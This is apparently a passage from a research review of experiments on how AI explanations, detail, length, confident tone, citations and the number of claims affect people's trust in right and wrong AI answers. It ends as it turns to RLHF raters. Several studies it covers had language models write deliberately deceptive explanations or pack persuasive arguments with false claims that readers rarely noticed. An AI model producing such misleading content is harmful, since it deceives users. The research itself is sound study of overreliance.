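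The other proposal is that people take an explanation as a sign of competence. An AI that can discuss triglycerides seems to know medicine, so people give its recommendation more weight. The mock jurors did something similar when they trusted the witness who remembered the Diet Pepsi.

Khanna and colleagues turn this into a formula. Suppose an AI with accuracy *μ* recommends one of five drugs and is equally likely to pick any of the four others when it is wrong. A student should then multiply the odds of the recommended drug against any other drug by *μ* / [(1 − *μ*)/4], which is about 11 when *μ* is 0.73. In the model, an explanation multiplies the odds again by

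exp(*λq*),

where *q* is how good the explanation seems and *λ* is how easily explanations sway the student. The average accuracy that students implicitly gave the AI went from 83.9% to 88.2% when it was right and from 75.8% to 79.2% when it was wrong. Put back into the formula, those averages suggest that an explanation multiplied the odds by roughly 1.4 and 1.2.

The model assumes that right and wrong answers come with equally convincing explanations, so any extra weight would be a mistake. Judging by the two multipliers, explanations of right answers may have been slightly more convincing, but the difference is too small to rely on. The formula also doesn't explain why *λ* is above zero. The competence account is one possible reason. In its favour, students who got explanations expected to learn slightly more from each piece of advice even before seeing it.

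#### Testing both ideas with car prices

In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tried to measure the steps by which an explanation leads to a mistake. They asked 200 people whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's, and could then change their own. The AI had been right 98% of the time in testing, so the researchers altered the data it received until it was right only half the time. About half of the participants also saw how much a few features of each car had contributed to the AI's answer.

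Afterwards, participants rated how clear the AI's reasoning was, how competent it seemed, and how responsible it was for the outcome. Someone who thinks the AI is responsible has less reason to put effort into checking its work. Matschak and colleagues then estimated how these ratings were linked to "negative consultations", in which someone dropped a right answer for the AI's wrong one.

People who found the AI clearer also rated it as more competent and more responsible, and higher ratings on both were linked to more negative consultations. The indirect links from clarity through these two ratings were about equally strong (0.21 and 0.22 in standardised units). Clarity was also directly linked to fewer negative consultations (−0.26), possibly because understanding the AI's reasoning helped people spot errors. Overall, clearer reasoning was linked to slightly more negative consultations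 (0.17).

This account of how an explanation could help and harm at once is sensible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned the explanations but not the ratings, which people gave after finishing the task. Someone who had followed the AI on most of the cars might call it competent to justify having done so.

The evidence from the randomised comparison is much weaker. Seeing explanations had a correlation of only 0.105 with negative consultations, or harmful switches, which is not statistically significant with 200 people. That correlation implies about 1.1 harmful switches per person with explanations and 0.85 without. Explanations correlated just as weakly with the ratings of competence and responsibility.

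In Matschak and colleagues' study, clearer reasoning had the same overall link (0.17) to helpful switches as to harmful ones, although they also conclude that it encourages harmful switches more readily. As in the other studies, the equal links look more like a general willingness to go along with the AI than a change in how well people tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

An experiment could separate the two accounts more directly by explaining only some of an AI's recommendations. If explanations make the AI seem competent, people should also follow the unexplained recommendations more. If people rely on explanations instead of checking, the effect should appear mainly on the explained recommendations and shrink when checking is easy.

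### Was it the detail?

Like the cockroach experiment, most of these studies compare an explanation with none, so they don't isolate the effect of specificity. The drug explanations, for example, also added medical vocabulary and an argument. Xu and colleagues say their instructions to GPT-4V could have encouraged a confident tone, so the skin explanations may also have sounded unusually sure.

In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT article on the skin study, Zewe reports that laypeople found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic, but the paper itself supports a narrower claim. Three dermatologists scored every explanation for correctness and for how much it would help with a diagnosis. When the AI was right, written explanations did better than heat maps and similar images, and this advantage was most noticeable among explanations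 with low scores. A low score could mean that an explanation was vague or that it was specific but wrong.

Vague text might persuade a layperson because it gives them less to check against the picture. They can look for "a blue-grey patch near the upper edge", but "irregular features" could describe almost any mole. A doctor might find the specific version more convincing because they know what a blue-grey patch would mean.

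*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* comes closer to varying the content by comparing more and less persuasive written explanations. None made people meaningfully more accurate than the AI's prediction alone did. An additional analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have made people worse at telling the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones. That analysis was exploratory, though, and persuasive explanations are not necessarily specific.

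## Do written rationales from language models make wrong answers more convincing?

In the cockroach experiment, each participant answered eight questions and saw a response from Theta, the invented AI, to each. The responses were right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to web pages, and each participant saw every combination once. Kim and colleagues took the links from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and found that the pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Participants could open the links but not search the web, and they got no feedback on their answers.

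| | Answer only | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Gave the right answer overall | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

Explanations persuaded about a third of the people who would otherwise have disagreed with right answers, but only about a fifth of those who would otherwise have disagreed with wrong ones. The 4.6-point rise in agreement with wrong answers isn't strong evidence by itself, because a difference that big between two sets of 308 answers would occur by chance about 15% of the time. But explanations also raised agreement with wrong answers when there were links, from 68.2% to 76.9%, and the two results together are hard to explain by chance.

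Participants thought explanations justified wrong answers as well as right ones. Among responses without links, those with explanations averaged 5.51 out of 7 for justification when Theta was wrong and 5.52 when it was right. Adding an explanation to a bare wrong answer also reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask Theta something else, from 65.3% to 27.6%.

Links worked better, raising agreement with right answers by about six points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by ten. When a response had both links and an explanation, people agreed with wrong answers almost as often as when they saw the answer alone.

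Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened links on all four questions that had them. When people opened a link beside a wrong answer, they still agreed with that answer about 63% of the time. They gave the right answer the other 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they didn't open a link. Reading the sources probably helped, though people who clicked may have been more careful or more doubtful to begin with. Explanations may also have discouraged clicking, since people opened a link in about 24% of cases with an explanation and 28% without one, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

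Before this experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use the real ChatGPT while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of their 48 tasks, and in nine of those 13 the person finally gave the same wrong answer. When people retried the tasks with follow-up questions, such as asking ChatGPT why it might be wrong, they went from a wrong answer to a right one in only 3 of 47 cases, although their confidence rose in 19. One person caught a mistake about grains of rice on the squares of a Go board after opening a source and realising that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong.

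The main experiment used questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so an explanation of a wrong answer would often have confirmed what a reader already suspected. People would probably accept fewer wrong answers on subjects they know something about.

### Checking claims against Wikipedia

Links help only if people open them. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the evidence is already on the screen. They split 80 people into five groups, and each person judged 20 claims that other people had written to fool readers, such as one about how many spacecraft have visited Neptune. The researchers gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, ten Wikipedia passages about each claim and asked it for a verdict with a short explanation. Its verdicts were right 78% of the time.

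| Share of claims that people judged correctly | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

People who read ChatGPT's explanations were right 74% of the time overall, about the same as people who read the passages (73%), and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse than chance. Some wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia. Others wrote that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

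The comparison with the claim-only group overstates the effect of the explanations, because that group saw no verdict from ChatGPT. Some of the fall from 49% to 35% would probably have happened if people had seen only the word "true" or "false". Among the medical students choosing drugs, wrong advice without an explanation caused most of the harm that wrong advice with an explanation did.

People who had both the passages and the explanation spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, so they seem to have read the passages. Yet when ChatGPT was wrong, they judged 43% of claims correctly, compared with 54% for people who had only the passages. With 16 people in each group, the difference could be noise. However, Kim and colleagues likewise found that people used links less successfully when they also had an explanation.

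### Explanations written to mislead or persuade

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations that deliberately argued for a false verdict, unlike ChatGPT's accidental mistakes about the Wikipedia claims. The 589 participants rated how true a statement was from 1 to 5, saw an AI's verdict on it, and could then change their rating. Some saw only "This is true" or "This is false". Others also saw a reason, which the researchers produced by having GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, complete the sentence "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". They generated several reasons for each headline and used a filter to keep the better ones.

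A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a misleading explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. In both cases, the explanation added a little over 40% to the verdict's effect.

The paper's title also makes a stronger claim, that deceptive explanations change people's beliefs more often than honest ones. The data do show bigger changes after deceptive explanations, but Danry and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, and it may not be a fair one. People may have had less to change after honest explanations, and the medical students' larger revisions after wrong advice may have a similar cause. Danry and colleagues suggest instead that false explanations may be more novel or emotional, as false news often is.

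Asking a language model for a more persuasive explanation doesn't necessarily make people follow its answer more. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 320 people used a table of facts to predict whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, all similar in length.

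People followed the AI more often when its prediction came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. The increase was less certain for persuasive explanations and seemed to fade for extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off.

The extra agreement did little for people's accuracy. Although the AI was right about 70% of the time, a substantial part of the extra agreement was with its wrong predictions. About 30% of people did better than the AI when they saw the prediction alone or with a neutral explanation, compared with about 23% when they saw it with either of the two persuasive explanations. That difference could be due to chance.

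### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment contained a contradiction. One supported the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil but gave the population as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

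The contradictions came from ChatGPT rather than from Kim and colleagues, and they affected only three questions, so those questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. Kim and colleagues also report less overreliance with contradictory explanations than with no explanation, but the difference is only about 3.5 points (69.7% against 73.2%) and could easily be chance. It seems clearer that many people missed the contradictions or didn't mind them, since about seven in ten accepted an answer when the text below it gave them grounds to reject it.

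Noticing a contradiction can help people reject a wrong explanation. When participants in the Wikipedia experiment overruled a wrong explanation, the most common reason they gave was that it contradicted itself (40.7%). One claim was that Charles Evans Hughes, a former US chief justice, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then said he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in a cemetery in the Bronx. One participant wrote that the explanation seemed to be "actually agreeing with the claim".

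Danry and colleagues found something similar with explanations that didn't logically support their verdict. When misleading explanations were logically invalid, people's belief ratings for false headlines were 0.35 points lower than when the explanations were valid. That difference is about as large as the average effect of adding a misleading explanation. For true headlines, the effect of bad logic was not statistically clear (*p* = 0.13). They suggest teaching people to spot bad arguments, which might help, though a logical argument can still start from a false date. Better models would presumably also contradict themselves less often, leaving readers with fewer warnings when an answer is wrong.

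### Reasoning traces and arguments for both sides

The explanations discussed so far supported an answer, but a reasoning trace may also contain doubts, checks and false starts. In one trace that Palod and colleagues reproduce, DeepSeek-R1 used a shortcut for an integral, wrote "But wait: Is that property always valid?" and then went through the proof.

Palod and colleagues' study used problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates who earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. A fourth group saw short summaries of the traces, which are closer to what many commercial chatbots show. The last group saw one argument that the answer was right and another that it was wrong.

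| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

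The last column shows what Palod and colleagues call "false trust". They write that traces and justifications significantly increased it, but by their own measure, it was highest when people saw no explanation. In a footnote, they attribute that high figure to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to judge an answer without an explanation. That is probably right, but it also means the explanations helped people judge the answers, and overall accuracy rose in every group that saw one.

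They also conclude that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But *d′*, which measures that ability, was higher with all three kinds of rationale than with bare answers. It was about 0.16 for bare answers, 0.44 for justifications, 0.54 for two-sided arguments and 0.57 for reasoning traces. Traces and two-sided arguments helped about equally, but people who saw both sides were more reluctant to accept any answer, right or wrong.

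All of these differences are somewhat uncertain, and the paper reports no significance tests for any of them. The share of wrong answers accepted fell from 54.2% to 46.9%, but a gap that size would appear by chance roughly three times in ten. The rise in right answers accepted with traces is better supported.

People seemed to use the reasoning trace as a clue to whether the answer was right. When they said the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, compared with 35.6% when they said it hadn't. They judged answers more accurately when the trace hadn't helped (66.7% against 55.8%), because most of those answers were wrong. A confusing trace may therefore be a reasonable warning sign, but clear traces seem to have made people too confident.

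#### What a second side costs

A two-sided explanation can cast doubt on a right answer. For the integral, the argument against the correct answer was mostly a list of possible mistakes, such as getting −1 instead of 1 in one step. A reader who doesn't know calculus might give this list some weight, even though it is no evidence of an actual mistake.

Si and colleagues found the same trade-off. Showing people arguments for and against a claim raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when that explanation was right. For the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins, the supporting argument repeated that rank and the opposing argument gave his true rank, fifth. Both supposedly came from Wikipedia, so a reader who didn't follow baseball had little basis for choosing.

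In other cases, ChatGPT couldn't make a real case for the wrong side, and both arguments led to the same answer. People often noticed this, and 26.9% of the reasons they gave for their judgements mentioned this agreement. The two-sided group also never saw a verdict from ChatGPT, which may explain some of the group's improvement in cases where ChatGPT was wrong.

### Why do the results differ?

One reason the two studies differ is the AI's accuracy. In the Wikipedia experiment, showing both sides lowered people's accuracy by 14 points when ChatGPT was right and raised it by 21 when ChatGPT was wrong, so it would raise overall accuracy only if ChatGPT were right less than 60% of the time. The same calculation for Palod and colleagues' study, comparing two-sided arguments with justifications, gives a threshold of about 64%. Their AI was right half of the time and ChatGPT was right 78% of the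 time, which is enough to explain why two-sided arguments looked good in their study and less good in the Wikipedia experiment.

The choice between links and explanations also depends on how accurate the AI is. If people behaved as they did in Kim and colleagues' experiment, links alone would lead to more right answers than explanations alone when the AI was right less than about 75% of the time. On the same assumption, if the AI were right 95% of the time, adding explanations to bare answers would raise people's accuracy from about 65% to 75%. But people would also accept more of the AI's few mistakes, which could still do a lot of damage in medicine or law. Kim and colleagues set the AI's accuracy at 50% to compare right and wrong answers evenly, and they acknowledge that good models were already far more accurate.

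Prior knowledge also matters, though not always in the expected direction. In the exam study, people who said they knew the answer to a problem immediately were most accurate with the bare answer (80.0%) and much less accurate with two-sided arguments (61.5%). People who said they couldn't solve it were only 46.7% accurate with the bare answer and between 51.2% and 58.9% accurate with the various explanations. Few people said they knew any answer immediately, so the 80.0% and 61.5% figures are especially rough.

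Feeling knowledgeable does little to protect people from misjudging explanations. Danry and colleagues found that people who rated their own knowledge of a topic more highly believed false headlines slightly more after reading misleading explanations. Scores on a test of careful thinking made no clear difference. In the Wikipedia experiment, people who wrongly rejected a correct explanation most often relied on a guess or on something they thought they knew. One had toured Alcatraz and wrongly remembered that well-behaved prisoners could use a music room there.

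The way researchers obtain wrong explanations also affects how convincing they are. Danry and colleagues filtered theirs for quality, so the effects they found may be larger than those of a typical model error. Kim and colleagues chose the answers and asked ChatGPT to defend them, but they report that its responses were similar to those it gave when asked only the question. The wrong explanations in the Wikipedia experiment came from ChatGPT's own mistakes, and some had flaws that a careful reader could find.

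Perhaps the most important difference is whether people can check the explanation for themselves. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an unusually good result on logic questions from the American law school admission test. When the AI was right, people agreed with it 89.2% of the time if they saw a language model's explanation and 62.5% of the time if they saw only the AI's prediction. When the AI was wrong, they found the right answer 47.5% of the time with the explanation and 27.5% without it. Explanations by human experts also helped in both cases, but less.

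People answered 72.5% of the questions correctly with the language model's explanations, and 48.5% with its prediction alone. These figures imply that the AI was right about 60% of the time, so people who read its explanations did better than they would have by copying its answers. In most of the other studies, explanations made people agree with the AI more but didn't make them much better at catching its mistakes.

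A likely reason is that a logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so readers can check an explanation's reasoning against the question itself. The engineering exam problems were also self-contained, but most participants didn't know enough mathematics or science to follow the solution. The explanation for the question about animals in space was easy to follow, but participants couldn't check the date of the cockroach's flight without opening a link.

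## Is it the detail, the length, the tone or the citations?

Most experiments on AI explanations change detail, length and tone at once. Differences in length can also complicate experiments that vary something else. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of tailored and friendly chatbot answers, tailoring also made the answers 21 words longer. The effect of tailoring alone was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for length, so the study couldn't separate its effect from that of length. A few experiments have varied these features more carefully, but none fully isolates specificity.

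### More facts, figures and sources

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, varied detail and tone at the same time. They asked 304 people in the US how likely some factual claims were to be true and how much they agreed with some opinions. People answered on a scale from 0 to 100, without the option of choosing 50, then read an AI response and answered again.

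A low-detail response contained one fact, one citation and at most one statistic, while a high-detail response contained at least two of each. Both kinds came in three tones. Hedged responses used words such as "might", assertive ones used words such as "undoubtedly", and neutral ones used neither kind of word.

Detail multiplied people's odds of changing sides by about 2.4 (a coefficient of 0.87 on the log-odds scale). Someone with a 20% chance of changing sides after a low-detail response would have about a 37% chance after a high-detail one. Detail also moved beliefs 3.72 points further towards the AI's position.

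These coefficients are a better guide than the paper's averages, which are 11.6 points of movement for both levels of detail. At least one of those averages must be a misprint, because the averages for the two tasks (15.4 for facts and 10.9 for opinions) imply about 13 points overall. Wu and colleagues let the effect of detail vary by tone in their model and used the hedged tone as the baseline, so 0.87 and 3.72 strictly describe the effect in hedged responses, which is slightly narrower than they suggest. They found no significant sign that the effect differed in the other tones.

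The experiment can't show which kind of detail persuaded people, because facts, statistics and citations increased together. The high-detail responses were presumably longer too.

It also can't show that people's trust was misplaced. In the fact-checking task, the AI was always right, although participants didn't know this. Their accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0% after they read its responses, so people who were persuaded by the detail were moving towards the truth. The statements in the other task were opinions, which had no right answer.

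### Longer rationales

Steyvers and colleagues come closer to isolating length, using models that were often wrong. Of their 301 participants, 179 saw the nine styles of answer, which varied in length and stated confidence. Each person read 40 answers and estimated the chance that each one was right. Long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest style gave no reasons.

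People were more confident in an answer when it came with a short explanation than with none, and even more confident when the explanation was long. The evidence for both differences is strong. The data were over 100 times as likely if a short explanation changed confidence as if it didn't, and 25 times as likely if long and short explanations had different effects as if they had the same effect.

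Longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC, which measures this ability, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and these data were about four times as likely if length made no difference as if it did. Both figures are below the 0.59 to 0.60 that people achieved with the models' ordinary explanations, probably because the researchers assigned the tone at random. "I am sure" was therefore no more common with right answers than with wrong ones, and anyone who took it seriously would have judged the answers less well.

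This is fairly good evidence that longer explanations give people unwarranted confidence. It doesn't show that people were responding to length itself, because the longer explanations also differed in content. One question was about two carts that collide and stick together. The long, confident explanation correctly used conservation of momentum, while the short one was wrongly based on conservation of velocity. A reader who knew some physics would have had good reason to prefer the long one.

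A much smaller experiment found that people caught the most errors when responses were of medium length. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, had 24 professionals judge 15 responses by OpenAI's GPT-5 to questions from a critical-thinking test. The researchers had planted an error in seven of the responses.

| Length of response | Wrong responses judged correctly (95% interval) | Right responses judged correctly (95% interval) |
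|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% (53–85%) |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% (72–88%) |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% (54–93%) |

A medium-length response may give enough reasoning to expose a mistake without burying it. But Friedman and colleagues sorted the responses into three length groups afterwards rather than choosing the lengths in advance, and each group had an average of just over two wrong responses. One question with an unusually obvious error could have produced the whole peak.

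The errors were also unusual because Friedman and colleagues changed only the final conclusion, so each wrong response contradicted the reasoning above it. Some participants noticed "a switch at the end". In most wrong answers from a language model, the reasoning supports the mistake, so a longer rationale might make the error harder to see, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Sounding sure

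Stated confidence clearly affected people's trust in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. With all three models, people trusted answers with "I am sure" most, those with "I am somewhat sure" less, and those with "I am not sure" least.

Wu and colleagues found that assertive responses were no more persuasive than neutral ones. Neutral responses moved beliefs 5.84 points further towards the AI than hedged ones did, and assertive responses moved them 3.42 points further. Only the neutral tone made people significantly more likely to change sides. The two experiments may not conflict, because "somewhat sure" is itself a hedge, whereas Wu and colleagues' neutral responses didn't mention confidence. Hedging seems to make people trust an answer less, but it's less clear that emphatic language increases trust.

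A confident tone misleads only if the model uses it regardless of how likely it is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues therefore estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's own confidence. They reused the judgements they had already collected, keeping only those where the two matched, such as when "I am not sure" accompanied an answer in which the model had little confidence.

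| | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| AUC, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| AUC, PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| AUC, GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With GPT-3.5's ordinary explanations, people's confidence differed from the model's accuracy by about 26 points on average, mostly because they were too confident, while the model's own confidence was off by about 10. Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between these two errors the calibration gap. Wording that matched the model's confidence closed most of the gap for GPT-3.5, and it helped people tell right answers from wrong ones with all three models.

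The real gain would probably be smaller, because Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs for "sure" and "not sure" that worked best on the same data. Still, when they averaged over every cut-off they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 0.203 and the AUC was 0.649, both better than with ordinary explanations.

Changing the tone also changed the content of some explanations. To produce the hedged versions, the researchers asked each model to explain why it wasn't sure. One short explanation of the carts question ended by recommending a different answer. In another experiment, with 81 people, the researchers had the models reword existing explanations instead, and the results were similar.

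Knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help people find the right one. On the multiple-choice questions, matched wording didn't make their own answers any more or less accurate. When people in these experiments rejected the model's answer and chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

### Citations that few people check

Citations are easier to separate from the rest of an answer, because researchers can add them without changing the text. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked ten questions of their own. GPT-4 wrote the answers, the researchers cut them to three sentences, and the participants rated their trust in each one from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant web pages or random links from other people's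 questions.

The average trust rating was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. In the main analysis, relevant citations raised trust by 0.394 points compared with none, and ratings were 0.268 points lower when the citations were random.

Ding and colleagues report that even random citations increased trust, but by their coefficients, the increase over no citations was only about 0.13 points, which could easily be chance. The margins of error are also too narrow, because the analysis treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten different people.

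People saw each citation only as a number, such as [1], unless they moved the mouse over it to reveal the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.77%. For the rest, they couldn't tell a random citation from a relevant one, so both kinds should have had the same effect. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, which isn't low enough to explain a drop of 0.268 points across all the answers. Much of that drop may reflect which people happened to be in each group.

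When people checked a random citation, their trust was no higher than for answers without citations. But they didn't seem to trust the chatbot less on later questions. People who checked citations also gave lower ratings in general, but checking may not have reduced their trust, since someone who already doubts an answer has more reason to check it.

Ding and colleagues didn't record whether the answers were right, so they can't say whether citations led people to trust wrong ones. Kim and colleagues' trivia experiment did measure this, and found that relevant links reduced agreement with wrong answers. Citations may therefore help people who read them while making an answer look more reliable to people who ignore them.

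*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) compared several kinds of label that chatbots could attach to their answers. Labels showing sources or confidence received the highest ratings for accuracy and trust, but the differences between labels were small. People rated right answers only slightly more accurate than wrong ones, with averages of 3.78 and 3.63, equivalent to an AUC of roughly 0.55.

### Does a precise number sound more expert?

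Precise numbers are a useful way to test specificity separately from length, because "$63" is no longer than "$60". Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer used such numbers in a 2014 study. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, participants saw suggestions such as "$60" or "$63" from members of an audience, then chose which of those people would advise them in later rounds. They preferred those who had given more precise numbers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* attributes the result to people taking precision as a sign of confidence.

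This preference depends on who is speaking. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) describe earlier experiments in which people relied more on fine-grained estimates, but not when they had reason to doubt the speaker's expertise or trustworthiness. *Context, precision, and social perception* reports two experiments in which people's impression of a speaker who used a precise number instead of an approximate one, such as "forty-nine minutes" instead of "fifty minutes", depended heavily on the context.

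Preferring the precise adviser can be sensible. In Yaniv and Foster's experiments, people's narrower estimates had smaller errors, so someone who says "$63" may know more than someone who says "$60". The same isn't necessarily true of a language model. These studies tested human speakers, so they don't show whether people draw the same conclusion about a chatbot. A precise figure might be quite persuasive to people who see chatbots as experts, but have no effect on those who already distrust them.

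### Packing an argument with facts

The largest experiments on this subject are about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to chatbots that tried to change their minds on one of 707 issues. They gave each chatbot one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's values, or provide facts and evidence.

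Of the eight instructions Hackenburg and colleagues compared, telling the chatbot to use facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.60 points on a 100-point scale, 27% more than the 8.34 points when the chatbot was simply told to be as persuasive as it could. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion.

One version of GPT-4o was also less accurate when it was told to use facts. Fact-checkers and an AI system rated 62% of its claims as accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. It made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10. If the counts were exactly 10 and 25, a listener would go from hearing about eight true claims and two false ones to hearing about fifteen true and ten false.

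For the same total number of claims, having more false ones didn't make a conversation with a chatbot more persuasive. One model changed people's minds no more when the researchers told it to make things up than when they told it to use real information. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. Still, people didn't appear to be any less persuaded when more of the claims were false.

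*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate the effect of claims from that of length. The AI systems were more persuasive than elite competitive debaters. When the researchers limited an AI to messages as short and slow as the debaters', its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than coached debaters.

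That limit reduced length, speed and claims together, so we can't tell which one mattered. In a separate analysis that included both the number of claims and the number of words, the number of claims had the stronger link to persuasion. Tone didn't explain the AI's advantage. The AI used less emphatic language and fewer hedges than the debaters, but adjusting for both made no difference.

Listeners were very bad at noticing inaccuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation correlated only 0.05 with their feeling that the other side had "lied or made things up".

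These results are strong evidence that conversations full of claims persuade people, but weaker evidence about trust in factual answers. Someone who changes their mind about a tax after hearing fifteen true claims may have good reason to. The number of claims also doesn't measure specificity. "Crime fell last year" and "burglary in Leeds fell by 14% last year" each count as one claim, although the second is much more specific.

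### How the features compare

| Feature | Effect on belief | Effect on discrimination | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, statistics and citations together | Moves people towards the AI's position | Not tested, because the AI was always right | Fair for persuasion, from one experiment |
| Length | Longer explanations raise confidence | No clear change | Good for confidence, weak for the idea that medium length is best |
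| Tone | Hedging lowers trust, and strong assertion may add little | Better when the wording matches the model's own confidence | Good for hedging, fair for matched wording |
| Citations | Raise trust slightly, with no clear gain from adding more | Relevant links can help | Fair for trust, limited for discrimination |
| Precise numbers | Make human advisers more appealing in some settings | Not tested | Fair for human advisers, none for AI |
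| Number of claims | More claims change political opinions more | People barely notice false claims | Strong for the link, weaker for claims as the cause |

Length has the best evidence of producing misplaced trust, because Steyvers and colleagues included wrong answers and measured how well people could tell them from right ones. People may also like length itself, since raters often prefer longer answers. But length is the hardest feature to separate from specificity, which is mostly what research on the psychology of detail is about.

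### The missing experiment

To isolate specificity, researchers would need to keep an answer's length the same, change only how specific it is, and include both right and wrong answers. For example, the two answers to the animals-in-space question in each pair below have the same number of words.

| | Specific | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Jellyfish flew first, aboard the Space Shuttle Columbia in June 1991. | Jellyfish flew first, aboard an American spacecraft in the early 1990s. |
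| Wrong | Cockroaches flew first, aboard the Soviet spacecraft Sputnik 10 in March 1961. | Cockroaches flew first, aboard a Soviet spacecraft some time in the 1960s. |

Every version would have the same tone and no citations. Each participant would see only one version of a given question and say whether the answer was right and how sure they were. If the rationales were longer, the researchers would have to lengthen the vague versions without making them sound padded, so they should first check that other readers find both versions equally clear.

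*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) edited wrong AI answers to closely match the right ones in format and specificity, so that specificity wouldn't reveal which answers were right. The missing experiment would use the same kind of editing to make some answers more specific than others, so part of it is already practical.

If people take specifics as a sign of knowledge, they should accept more right answers and more wrong ones, with little change in how well they tell the two apart (*d′*). If specifics help people spot mistakes, *d′* should rise. Both could happen at once, and the result might depend on how much people know about the subject. The researchers could test this by including some questions on subjects that participants know about.

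The experiment would need about 1,000 independent judgements of wrong answers in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 78% to 83%. Detecting a similar-sized difference between specificity's effects on right and wrong answers would take more than twice as many. Kim and colleagues' trivia experiment had 308 judgements for each combination.

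## Do human raters reward detail over accuracy?

When people compare answers to help train a language model, their mistakes can affect what the model later writes for everyone else. In RLHF, raters typically pick the better of two answers to the same question, and developers fit the reward model's score for each answer, *r*, to predict those choices. In the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer *a* to answer *b* is

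σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%.

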